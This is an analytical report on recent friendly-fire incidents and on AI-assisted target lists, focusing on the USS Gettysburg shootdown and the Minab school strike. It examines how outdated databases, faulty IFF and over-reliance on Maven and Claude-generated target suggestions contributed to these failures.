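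Outsiders had far less evidence to work with for PS752. Iran kept the airliner's flight recorders for more than six months before sending them to France. Both had stopped about 19 seconds after the first missile struck, and they recorded only what happened on board. Recordings of the operator's screen, or of his attempts to reach his command, would answer the questions on which Iran and Canada differ, but Iran has not disclosed any, if they exist. Canada therefore qualified its most important findings with "likely", whereas Hickman could quote the crew in the Kunduz case.

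On 27 March 2026, the day the four states filed their counter-memorial, the ICAO Council amended its rules for accident investigations to keep conflicts of interest from halting or compromising inquiries (ICAO, 2026). According to an ICAO presentation, a state "may" hand an investigation to another state or to a regional body, or invite observers from ICAO or other countries, so a government that wants to keep an inquiry to itself could apparently still do so. The amendment applies from 23 November 2028.

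## 2024 to 2026: friendly fire in the Red Sea, Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz

On 28 January 2024 a militia's drone killed three American soldiers and wounded more than 70 other people at Tower 22, a small base in Jordan near the borders with Syria and Iraq. Soldiers at the base had seen an object on their screen but did not know what it was, and they treated it as harmless. Eleven months later, in the Red Sea, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg failed to identify two American jets on its screen, took them for missiles and fired its own missiles at them.

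### The drone at Tower 22

Officials at first suggested that the base's defences had misidentified the drone as an American one returning at about the same time. Within days a preliminary assessment undermined that account, and officials said the drone had probably flown too low to be detected, according to The Spokesman-Review. An airman who had served at the base told The Intercept (2024) that one of its radars was "broken 80 percent of the time".

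The Army's final inquiry reached a different conclusion. The Washington Post (2025) obtained the report, although the Army withheld more than half of its 4,500 pages. Shortly after 4 a.m. the watch team received a warning that militias on social media were discussing a drone attack, and the base's second-in-command told the team to "stay vigilant". At 5:30 the team was watching an American drone finish a surveillance flight. A minute later an unknown object appeared on their screen, approaching from the south, but they kept their attention and their main camera on the American drone as it landed. Nobody assessed the object or ordered people into the bunkers. It exploded in the living quarters at 5:35.

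The team did not label the attacking drone as friendly, but the friendly drone distracted them, and the militia may have timed the attack to take advantage of this. The team told investigators that they had seen only two objects, which they took for birds or judged too far away to matter. Their radars did not show whether an object was a drone.

The inquiry put much of the blame on the operations centre, where a tired crew on 12-hour shifts was unsure who was responsible for what. It also faulted the base's leaders for underestimating the risk, but their superiors had underestimated it too. Four months earlier the Army's Middle East headquarters had refused the base a system that could shoot down drones, because only one was available and troops in the United States needed it for training. It had also refused a better radar. The watch team had only electronic equipment for disabling or diverting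 drones, so they might not have stopped this one, but they had four minutes to wake people up. The Army told one victim's family that four officers had faced discipline, but did not name the officers.

### A cruiser that had missed the planning

The Gettysburg was the first cruiser to come out of a controversial, years-long modernisation programme, according to the American Homefront Project's *Details remain murky on why a Navy cruiser launched a missile* (2025). It was in charge of air defence for the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and the ships sailing with it, but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with them. A planned ten-day joint exercise had shrunk to two days because the Navy was short of refuelling ships, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The cruiser rejoined the group in the Red Sea on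 18 December 2024.

Three days later the group launched its first strikes on the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel movement that had been attacking ships. Nobody from the Gettysburg had helped plan the strikes. Members of its watch team did not understand when they would happen, how the jets would return or how the Houthis might respond.

The response came sooner than the crew expected. The group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, an official told The War Zone (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*). It also heard reports of more drones. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence. The reassignment surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern.

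### Two missiles in about a minute

Air Force Times gives the fullest chronology, in Coordinated Universal Time, which is three hours behind Yemen. As the jets were returning late that evening, watch teams were changing over in the cruiser's combat information centre. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage because a helicopter was landing on the ship. The radar on the E-2D Hawkeye, the carrier's early-warning aircraft, was also malfunctioning. People on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had landed.

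In fact, several aircraft were still in the air. A jet approaching a carrier flies towards the ships the cruiser is protecting, just as an anti-ship missile would. The system showed two F/A-18 Super Hornets as "unknown", and the crew mistook them for Houthi cruise missiles.

At 23:25 the cruiser fired an SM-2, a surface-to-air missile, at a Super Hornet that had been refuelling other jets. The jet's two crew members assumed the missile was meant for a drone until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit, and both survived. At about the same time, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on something others had identified as a missile, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

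About a minute after the first launch, the cruiser fired again, at a jet that had just refuelled from the first jet. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts that the pilot switched on the afterburners and told the weapons officer to wait one more second before ejecting. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

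Some people called for a ceasefire, but the cruiser's crew either ignored or did not hear them. The battle watch captain, who was following the fight on the admiral's behalf, gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. Only a very quick order could have prevented the second launch, but the delay was still dangerous because the crew might have fired at the third aircraft.

### How the friendly labels got lost

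Two signals should have identified a returning jet as friendly. Each aircraft on Link 16 broadcasts its position and identity in a PPLI message, and its transponder replies to IFF interrogations in Mode 5, the encrypted successor to Mode 4. The ship's computers should then attach that reply to the correct track, including in the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft into one shared picture.

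Link 16 had been getting noticeably worse for weeks. On the night of the shootdown, it failed at about 18:00 and came back just after 21:00, more than two hours before the launches, so the outage alone cannot explain why the jets had no friendly label. The investigation also lists a problem with PPLI messages. A ship that does not receive or process these messages can be connected to the link without its crew knowing which aircraft are their own.

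Watchstanders, the sailors on duty at the consoles, told investigators about several kinds of IFF failure:

- Sometimes the display was stale, meaning that it showed old replies. A jet flying at 130 metres per second covers almost four kilometres in 30 seconds, so a reply that is 30 seconds old appears well behind the aircraft that sent it.
- Sometimes Mode 5 replies did not appear at all. To the operator, a jet that had answered correctly looked the same as a missile, which cannot answer.
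- Sometimes IFF data did not correlate with CEC. The ship could then have a friendly reply and a radar track from the same jet without connecting them, and the track would stay "unknown".

The trouble on the Gettysburg was at the receiving end, whereas in 2003 the Tornado's own transponder had probably failed. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the ship automatically sends a Mode 5 query before any launch, and a friendly reply blocks the shot. The Gettysburg's trouble could also have disabled this last automatic safeguard, because a reply can't block the shot if the computer loses it.

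### Who knew about the faults

Many of the relevant facts did not reach the people who needed them. Early in the deployment, the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the system that lets the cruiser share tracks and identities with other units, according to Business Insider. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the operators who came on duty during the shift change did not know that the IFF was malfunctioning.

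| What there was to know | Who knew | Who did not know, or did not act | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFF failed often | Several of the cruiser's watchstanders | The team on duty at the time of the shootdown | The War Zone |
| The ship's sharing of tracks and identities was badly degraded | The Navy, from early in the deployment | The team on duty, who believed that Link 16 and IFF were working | Business Insider, Air Force Times |
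| CEC was not working | The ship's crew | Higher command, because the crew did not report it | Station HYPO |
| The Aegis software had faults that delayed messages | The Navy's engineering command | The ship's crew | Station HYPO |
| The jet had answered in Mode 5 before the helicopter landed | At least one operator on the cruiser | The operator did not stop the launch | Station HYPO |
| The jet's radar emissions identified it | Another operator, who reported this by pressing a button | The captain, because the report got stuck in the computer | Station HYPO |
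| The jet was friendly | People on the carrier, one of whom said so by radio | The cruiser's crew, who apparently did not take it in | Station HYPO |

The last five rows are weaker evidence. Eyer wrote in February 2025, ten months before the Navy published its investigation, and he does not name his sources. He also seems to be partly wrong about CEC. If watchstanders noticed that IFF data did not correlate with CEC, then CEC must have been running at least some of the time.

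The first row alone shows why the handover mattered. If a working IFF system fails to show replies from 2 in every 100 friendly jets, and a faulty one fails to show replies from 40, a friendly jet is 20 times as likely to appear without a reply on the faulty system. An operator who knew about the fault would have little reason to suspect a jet that showed no reply, but one who thought the system was working would have good reason to, especially an hour or two after real missiles had arrived.

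### "Neither reasonable nor prudent"

On 4 December 2025 the Navy published a heavily redacted, 152-page version of its command investigation. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who commanded a different carrier strike group, oversaw the investigation. The investigators concluded that Hodges's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", and that it was wrong given all the information available to him. He had "low situational awareness", and his team could not help him regain it. The investigators accepted that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had limited his choices.

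The investigators also blamed others in the strike group. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their finding that watchstanders across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The watchstanders had failed to provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior may be making a mistake. The investigators thought the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that they also found people throughout the chain of command had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" from poor equipment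 and inexperience in the group.

This test was stricter than the one Fogarty applied when he excused the captain of the Vincennes for acting reasonably on what his crew told him. Hodges's crew told him that missiles were coming, so he might have been cleared too under Fogarty's test. The newer standard seems better for a captain whose crew had been seeing IFF failures for weeks, because it gives captains a reason to find out what is broken before they have to rely on it.

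It is not clear what happened to Hodges as a result. Several outlets reported that the Navy "relieved" him in January 2025, but naval officers use that word for any ordinary change of command as well as for a dismissal, and The Washington Times reports that he had completed a standard two-year tour. According to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*, a senior Navy official said that the measures taken against those involved ranged from requalification for watch duties to procedures under military law. The official would not say who had received which measure: "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world."

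Secrecy had already caused trouble inside the strike group before the investigation came out. An account by the pilot of the destroyed jet appeared on social media, and the investigators attributed the leak to the aircrew's anger that nobody seemed to be held accountable or to be preventing a repeat. Kirk Lippold, who commanded the destroyer USS Cole when al-Qaeda attacked it in 2000, told Task & Purpose that the public and Congress needed to see the root causes and who had been held accountable for them.

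### The case for blaming the equipment

The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three causes: too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion in the strike group. It does not mention equipment. The Aviationist wrote that no mechanical failures had contributed, although the same article describes the malfunctions in the cruiser's IFF and the Hawkeye's radar.

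Yet on the day of the release, Navy officials told reporters that they had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in Aegis. One said that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". If so, other crews faced the same risk, and better teamwork on the Gettysburg would not have removed it. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) repeats a figure from another account of the investigation, that the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average. The figure is second-hand, but it fits what the watchstanders described.

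Eyer makes the strongest case against the equipment and the Navy engineering command that supplied it. He says that the command rushed out the Aegis program that handles IFF and did not tell the ship about its known faults. PPLI messages, electronic-warfare reports and Mode 5 replies persistently got stuck in the program, and any of them could have identified the jet. He writes that the engineers normally leave only trivial faults in a program, but these were serious. He adds that the Gettysburg had passed its pre-deployment training with a performance that would once have failed, because the Navy has too few such ships to hold one back.

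He concludes that the shootdown was "inevitable", which goes too far. By his own account, two operators on the cruiser and someone on the carrier had identified the jet, and any of them might have stopped the launch by speaking up more forcefully. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, gives a more balanced view in Task & Purpose. He thinks the faulty equipment made misidentification more likely, that the watchstanders were not adequately trained, and that the order to fire was still wrong.

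But Eyer is right that the captain's share of the blame depends on what he could have known. The investigators wrote that Hodges had been able to understand and mitigate the condition of his equipment. That is reasonable for the symptoms, which his own watchstanders had seen, but much less so for hidden software defects if the Navy's engineers knew about them and said nothing. The crew at Dhahran in 1991 were in a similar position, because the office responsible for Patriot knew about the clock error and sent them only a vague warning.

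The criticism that people relied too much on the technology has the same weakness. A crew under missile attack has to rely on its screens for most things. It can distrust the IFF while still trusting the radar only if someone has told it that the IFF is broken. The Navy's remedies at least address both the technology and the people using it. Besides correcting the software, the Navy began 15 new training initiatives.

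### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

In February 2024 a German warship in the Red Sea also fired on an American MQ-9 Reaper drone by mistake. According to Business Insider, the missiles did not reach the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

Losses were much heavier in March 2026, when three American F-15E fighters were shot down over Kuwait in the first days of the war between the United States and Iran. The first official account attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, but some press reports said a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter was responsible. Nine months later, the Associated Press still attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences in Toropin (2026), *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*.

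The two versions do not necessarily conflict, since a country's fighters are part of its air defences, but an investigator would look for different evidence in each case. The crew of a ground battery depends on radar, IFF and data links, so investigators would first check the battery's recordings and whether it had the right codes. A fighter pilot may also be able to look at the other aircraft, as the F-15 pilots did over Iraq in 1994, and usually has a controller to ask. In either case, investigators would need to know whether Kuwaiti and American units were sharing tracks, and why nobody corrected the mistake before the third jet was lost. The public accounts do not answer these questions or show that AI played a role.

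### The F-16 near Hormuz and a new official term

On Friday 4 December 2026, an American F-16 crashed off the coast of Oman, near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected and survived. Several outlets reported that an uncrewed boat rescued the pilot (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*).

Iranian officials soon said that another American aircraft had hit the jet. On Saturday, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that American investigators also suspected friendly fire, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US military says another American aircraft mistakenly targeted F-16 near Hormuz*. Central Command gave the first public American explanation on Sunday, according to *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026). Its preliminary assessment was that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect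 targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The incident followed several Iranian drone and missile threats to commercial ships and American forces.

An official confirmed to Toropin, on condition of anonymity, that American forces had fired on the F-16. Slayton writes that it is unclear whether they hit it. Central Command's statement does not identify the other aircraft or its weapon, or explain why anyone took the F-16 for an enemy. It does not mention IFF or data links, and gives no indication that AI was involved. The command says a full investigation is under way. In the Gettysburg case, the Navy took almost a year to publish its findings about the faulty IFF and the shift change, which is a reason not to guess at the result of this investigation.

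The same Sunday, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting", defined as "the engagement of U.S. or allied forces by friendly units". In ordinary English, the new term describes the attack on the Kunduz hospital just as well as the loss of the F-16, although the hospital falls outside the official definition. "Friendly fire" made clear that a force had attacked its own side. The new term also implies that the mistake lay in choosing the target, before investigators have established whether a person chose wrongly or a fault had removed the jet's friendly label.

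## Computer-assisted target lists, from Gaza in 2023 to the Minab school in 2026

The crew of the Gettysburg had minutes to identify a moving object, but staff planning a strike on a building can study it for years. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, two American cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American records still listed the site as part of a Revolutionary Guard base. Software had helped to put it on that day's target list, and people disagree about how much that mattered. The same argument had started two years earlier over strikes in Gaza.

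### Lavender and the Gospel

In November 2023 and April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, described two systems the Israeli army was using in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender recommends people. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that Lavender gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it had marked about 37,000 people.

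About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked several hundred of these names by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the evidence behind each name. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to make sure that the target was a man. If those figures held for the whole list, then

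37,000 × 10% = 3,700 people wrongly marked,

37,000 × 20 seconds ≈ 206 hours of checking.

One officer could have approved everyone on the list in about five working weeks. Checking whether a target is male catches women the software has marked by mistake, but not men it has marked only because they share a militant's nickname or use a militant's old phone.

The army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts examine each target independently.

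Other sources support some of the wider account. The army had already described the Gospel on its website as a way to produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that Israel once found 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine now produced 100 a day, of which the army attacked half. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that after the Hamas attack of October 2023 the army had let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a single strike, and the army acknowledged that it had changed its rules. But the 10 per cent and 20-second figures still come only from what the officers told +972. The army has not published the sample, so nobody outside can repeat the check.

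### What Maven does

The American system in use on 28 February was the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone video. Maven is now both a coordination system and a decision-support system. It brings imagery, intelligence records and unit positions together on one display. Staff can call up a site, propose it as a target, rank it against others and pass it on for approval.

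Maven also contained Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, a company then in dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. This could mean that Claude found sites in intelligence reports that nobody had considered, or only that it sorted and summarised a list people had already drawn up. The second seems closer to what happened with Minab. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) recounts that staff fed the site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven returned it as a recommended target for the first day. It is not publicly known whether Claude handled that entry.

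*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. That is about one target every 86 seconds on the first day, and about 430 a day over the month. If Claude suggested about 1,000 targets and the attackers hit slightly more than that, staff may have rejected very few suggestions. Alternatively, the reports may be using the same number for targets suggested and targets struck. Kochavi gave both the number of targets produced for Gaza and the share attacked, but no comparable pair of figures exists for Iran.

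*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026; also carried by Air Force Times) cites Pentagon data from 2024 or earlier that often comes up in this debate. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. These figures measure how well Maven recognised objects in images, which does not seem to have been the problem in Minab. The building was easy to find, and its label in the records was wrong before Maven received it.

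### A base that became a school

The school's site was originally part of a navy base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, The New York Times (2026) reported. A wall separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. By 2017 the school apparently had separate entrances, and a 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to Torpey. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

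In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the target database, so the note never reached the people who later planned the strike. The Decoder adds that analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

That database is MIDB, the Modernized Integrated Database, which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering changes by hand. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. The DIA intends to replace MIDB with a more automated system called MARS, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System, but the change is years behind schedule. GAO reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

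Nobody has reported a software defect in either the analyst's tool or MIDB, and each apparently stored what people typed into it. The missing link between them was a design fault, because an analyst could do the job properly and record the finding without affecting the list from which commanders chose targets.

The pictures used for the strike were also seven years old, according to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder. If so, they dated from about 2019, after the wall was finished and the playground markings were in place. Their age cannot be the whole explanation if a commercial picture from 2018 already showed a school. The military's pictures may have been less clear than the commercial one, or nobody may have looked at them closely.

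### The checks before launch

The software used to develop targets included alerts telling users to verify old intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which relays CNN's reporting. Two of the sources told Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders had bypassed these warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. They believed this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

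Much depends on what the alerts contained. If several hundred entries all carried the same notice that they were overdue for review, a commander would have learned only that the database was old, which everyone in the field already knew. As far as anyone has reported, the commanders saw this general warning but not the analyst's note about this particular building.

Target vetting, the optional check on a site's intelligence, might have brought the two together. Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the American side of the war, reviewed its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether it also asked for vetting. A former senior intelligence official quoted by The Decoder considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip this step for the first day of a new campaign. If CENTCOM did not ask, it went to war using old data without the one check designed for that problem. If it did ask, the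 agencies passed a school as a naval facility even though one of their own analysts had noticed the changes seven years earlier.

The doctrine has a weakness because it reserves vetting mainly for risky sites, and staff have to judge the risk from the information they already have. To anyone relying on MIDB, the school looked like an ordinary part of a military compound, so they would have had no reason to vet it more carefully.

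The no-strike list may not have protected the school either. A former Pentagon employee told TribLive that officials knew the list was out of date, and that work on updating it stopped under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. No public account establishes whether the school was on the list. None of the Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists, whose numbers had fallen sharply, reviewed the site before the launch.

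Officers at CENTCOM then created the coordinates from the DIA's outdated data, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), the Oman Observer's reprint of the Times report. Maven had cut the time needed to work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff expected it to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though Torpey writes that it is not clear why. If they believed the software had already checked the entry, they had less reason to check it themselves.

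The usual safeguard is to check the target again just before attacking. A person quoted by The Intercept (2026) described this as corroborating the target with other intelligence and examining the site, and any civilians there, in as near to real time as possible. A current image of the Minab site would have shown a schoolyard and, on a school morning, might also have shown children.

The missiles seem to have landed where they were aimed. Amnesty International (2026) found that the school building was struck directly, along with 12 other structures in the neighbouring compound, which suggests that planners had chosen the building as an aim point. The strike would count as a hit in a first-phase damage assessment.

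### How many people died

Boys studied on the school's ground floor and girls on the floor above, though many news reports call it a girls' school. When the war began, the staff announced that the school was closing and telephoned parents to collect their children. Many parents later said they had half an hour or less before the missiles came.

Published death tolls range from 156 to 182:

| Source | Deaths | Basis |
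|---|---|---|
| Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) | At least 165 | Press report, March |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) | At least 175 | Press report, March |
| Amnesty International | 168, including over 100 children | Its own investigation, March |
| Minab's prosecutor, in Airwars (2026) | 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child | Official count, April |
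| Iranian state media, in Cohen | 168 children and 14 adults | Repeated by CNN in July |
| Airwars | At least 157, including 123 children | Names, checked against other sources by October |
| UN fact-finding mission, in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) | 157, including 123 children | Its own inquiry, September |

The lower figures are the best supported. Early counts were difficult because many bodies were unidentifiable. The prosecutor cut the official total from 168 to 156 after further investigation, including DNA tests. Airwars, a British group that records civilian deaths, used a different method and identified 157 dead by name. The figure of 182 probably arose because somebody mistook the old total of 168 people for a count of children and added the adults again.

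### An inquiry without a published report

Officials later told Bloomberg that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. According to Cohen, the first two phases of the damage assessment also indicated this within a week. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military investigation had found American forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). President Trump nevertheless told reporters that month that Iran had hit the school. On 11 March The New York Times published the preliminary finding that the military had made a targeting mistake. The same day, Ali and Stewart (2026) reported on the old data in *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*.

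The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation and gave it to a general from outside CENTCOM, whom it has not named. The general submitted a report in April to CENTCOM, which kept it. An American official told Cohen that the command needed to look further because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

By early July nobody had ordered the third phase of the damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Three sources told Cohen that this phase almost always happens straight after a noteworthy strike. The official replied that the investigation was meant to replace it and had to be independent of every agency with a role in the strike. One of the sources said both could have gone ahead at the same time.

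The official has a point about the DIA, which had supplied the outdated data and would have been examining the results of its own work. But that is a reason to have somebody else check the DIA's findings, and it doesn't justify leaving the evidence unexamined for four months. The sources suspected another motive. In 2025 a third-phase assessment by the DIA had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and Hegseth's department later dismissed the agency's director.

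The delay also made it harder for commanders to avoid repeating the mistake. American forces kept striking targets in Iran, many of them from the same database, but CENTCOM restricted what investigators had learned in interviews to a handful of officers. A separate safety investigation could have passed on the lessons without waiting for decisions on discipline.

In March more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth asking about the role of Maven and other AI tools in identifying the site. In early July Associated Press (2026) noted that more than 120 days had passed without a final accounting. On 13 July a group of Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand demanded the findings within a week, but did not get them. Trump told Fox News that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report.

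A Bloomberg investigation published on 18 September reported that the strike had followed from a series of preventable failures. Iranian state media relayed the report that month, and Torpey summarises it. Officials involved in the Pentagon's review described three failures to Bloomberg: bad intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, and too much reliance on Maven. The same week a UN fact-finding mission said there were reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

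On 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a publication date. Two days later Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). On 26 November, after the elections, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

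Almost everything known about the inquiry therefore comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg or CNN. Later articles mostly repeat those two outlets' reports. The Decoder credits its account of the 2019 note to the Los Angeles Times, but the account appears to go back to a Bloomberg story. The officials agree that the data was old. Their views of the software are harder to assess, because CENTCOM, the DIA and Palantir each look better if the main failure was somebody else's.

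### The case that people and old data were to blame

Semafor stated this position in the headline of a March article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The error was in the database years before the war. An analyst noticed it, nobody corrected the entry, and commanders bypassed the warnings. The retired general David Petraeus believes a person then approved the strike, though this is his own assessment and not a finding. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former officials also told O'Connor that AI systems in the war had largely done what their programmers intended.

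In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people in a strike that involved no AI. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that his agency had picked the wrong building using outdated maps, and that the databases meant to catch such mistakes still listed the embassy at its old address. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said the targeting profession had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

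Semafor's headline now looks too confident, because six months after it ran, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's own reviewers had criticised the reliance on Maven. Semafor was right that no AI had classified a school as a base, but that doesn't settle whether people would have looked harder without the software.

### The case that speed made checking impossible

Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that whether an AI system mistook the school for a target is too narrow a question. Even if AI did not create the faulty intelligence, it can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make judgements.

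When a list takes weeks to prepare by hand, somebody has to open the folder on each site, look at the pictures and write a justification, and may notice the football pitch while doing so. This check was a by-product of slow work, so software that assembles the list in minutes removes it without anyone deciding to. Officers still give formal approval, but they see a finished recommendation. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review such material is "exceedingly small", and that design flaws can easily lead to outsized problems when machines do so much of the work. Bloomberg's sources likewise said that the pace of the first day had left less time for further confirmation.

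Still, "impossible" is too strong. The United States and Israel chose when to start the war, and staff could have examined the first day's targets beforehand. Suppose that someone needs 15 minutes to compare a site with a recent satellite image and a public map. For 1,000 targets that comes to

1,000 × 15 minutes = 250 hours,

or ten hours' work for 25 people. For all 13,000 targets in the first month it would have taken 3,250 hours, which 11 people could manage at ten hours a day. Proper vetting takes far longer than this, but a quick look of this kind would probably have been enough to raise doubts about Minab.

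So checking was still possible at that pace. More plausibly, the pace made checking look like an obstacle, which fits the commanders' reported "expediency", and Maven made it look unnecessary, since some staff expected it to catch stale records. Larry Lewis, who founded a centre on AI at CNA and has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that copies existing procedures can produce that kind of error faster. He thought the biggest risk was that nobody would check the answer afterwards, and cared less whether a person or a machine had made the decision.

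### The case for better-linked software

Some targeting experts draw the opposite lesson and want more automation. The information that would have saved the school was in at least three places: the analyst's note, the school's website and Google Maps. A person checking a thousand entries may never look at such sources, but software could compare every entry with them and send any contradictions to an analyst. After the strike, Palantir added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies.

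This is the most practical of the three arguments, because it names a repair and because the missing link was so plainly a fault. Its difficulty lies in what happens after the software raises a flag. Suppose that 1 per cent of 13,000 entries are seriously wrong, and that the software flags 90 per cent of the wrong entries but also 10 per cent of the correct ones. Then

13,000 × 1% × 90% = 117 real errors flagged,

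13,000 × 99% × 10% = 1,287 false alarms.

Only one flag in 12 would point to a real error. An analyst with time would rather check 1,404 entries than 13,000, but a commander in a hurry who finds nothing wrong in the first ten may well override the rest. If CNN's sources are right, commanders had overridden the old-data alerts before Minab. A flag reading "Google Maps shows a school here" would be harder to dismiss than a notice that a review is overdue, but someone would still need the authority to delay the strike.

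Lewis also said that militaries seldom ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. Palantir's new checks appeared within months of the strike, which suggests that technical difficulty had little to do with their absence before it.

### What evidence would decide

The three arguments are partly compatible. Old data made the error possible, linked databases could have exposed it, and slower or more careful staff could have found it anyway. The arguments differ on what would have happened if the United States had drawn up the list without Maven, and several kinds of record are relevant to that question.

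The first is any earlier target list. American planners had prepared for a possible war with Iran long before 2026. If an older plan, made by hand, already had the school building as an aim point, people were ready to strike it without help from AI. If the building was added only after staff ran the candidate targets through Maven, the software played a larger part. Even then, investigators would need to see how the ranking worked, since Maven might have ranked the site highly because the database listed it as a naval facility.

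Maven's logs should record who opened the entry, when, and for how long. They could also show how many recommendations the staff rejected. Ninety rejections in a thousand would suggest that people were reviewing the list, and two or three that they were approving it without review. The timing of the overridden warnings also matters, because an officer who dismissed an alert three weeks before the war was not short of time, even if staff were on 28 February.

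CENTCOM and the intelligence agencies must also know whether anybody requested vetting for this site and what the answer was. If the agencies vetted and approved it, the argument from speed is weaker, because the mistake got through a slow check by specialists.

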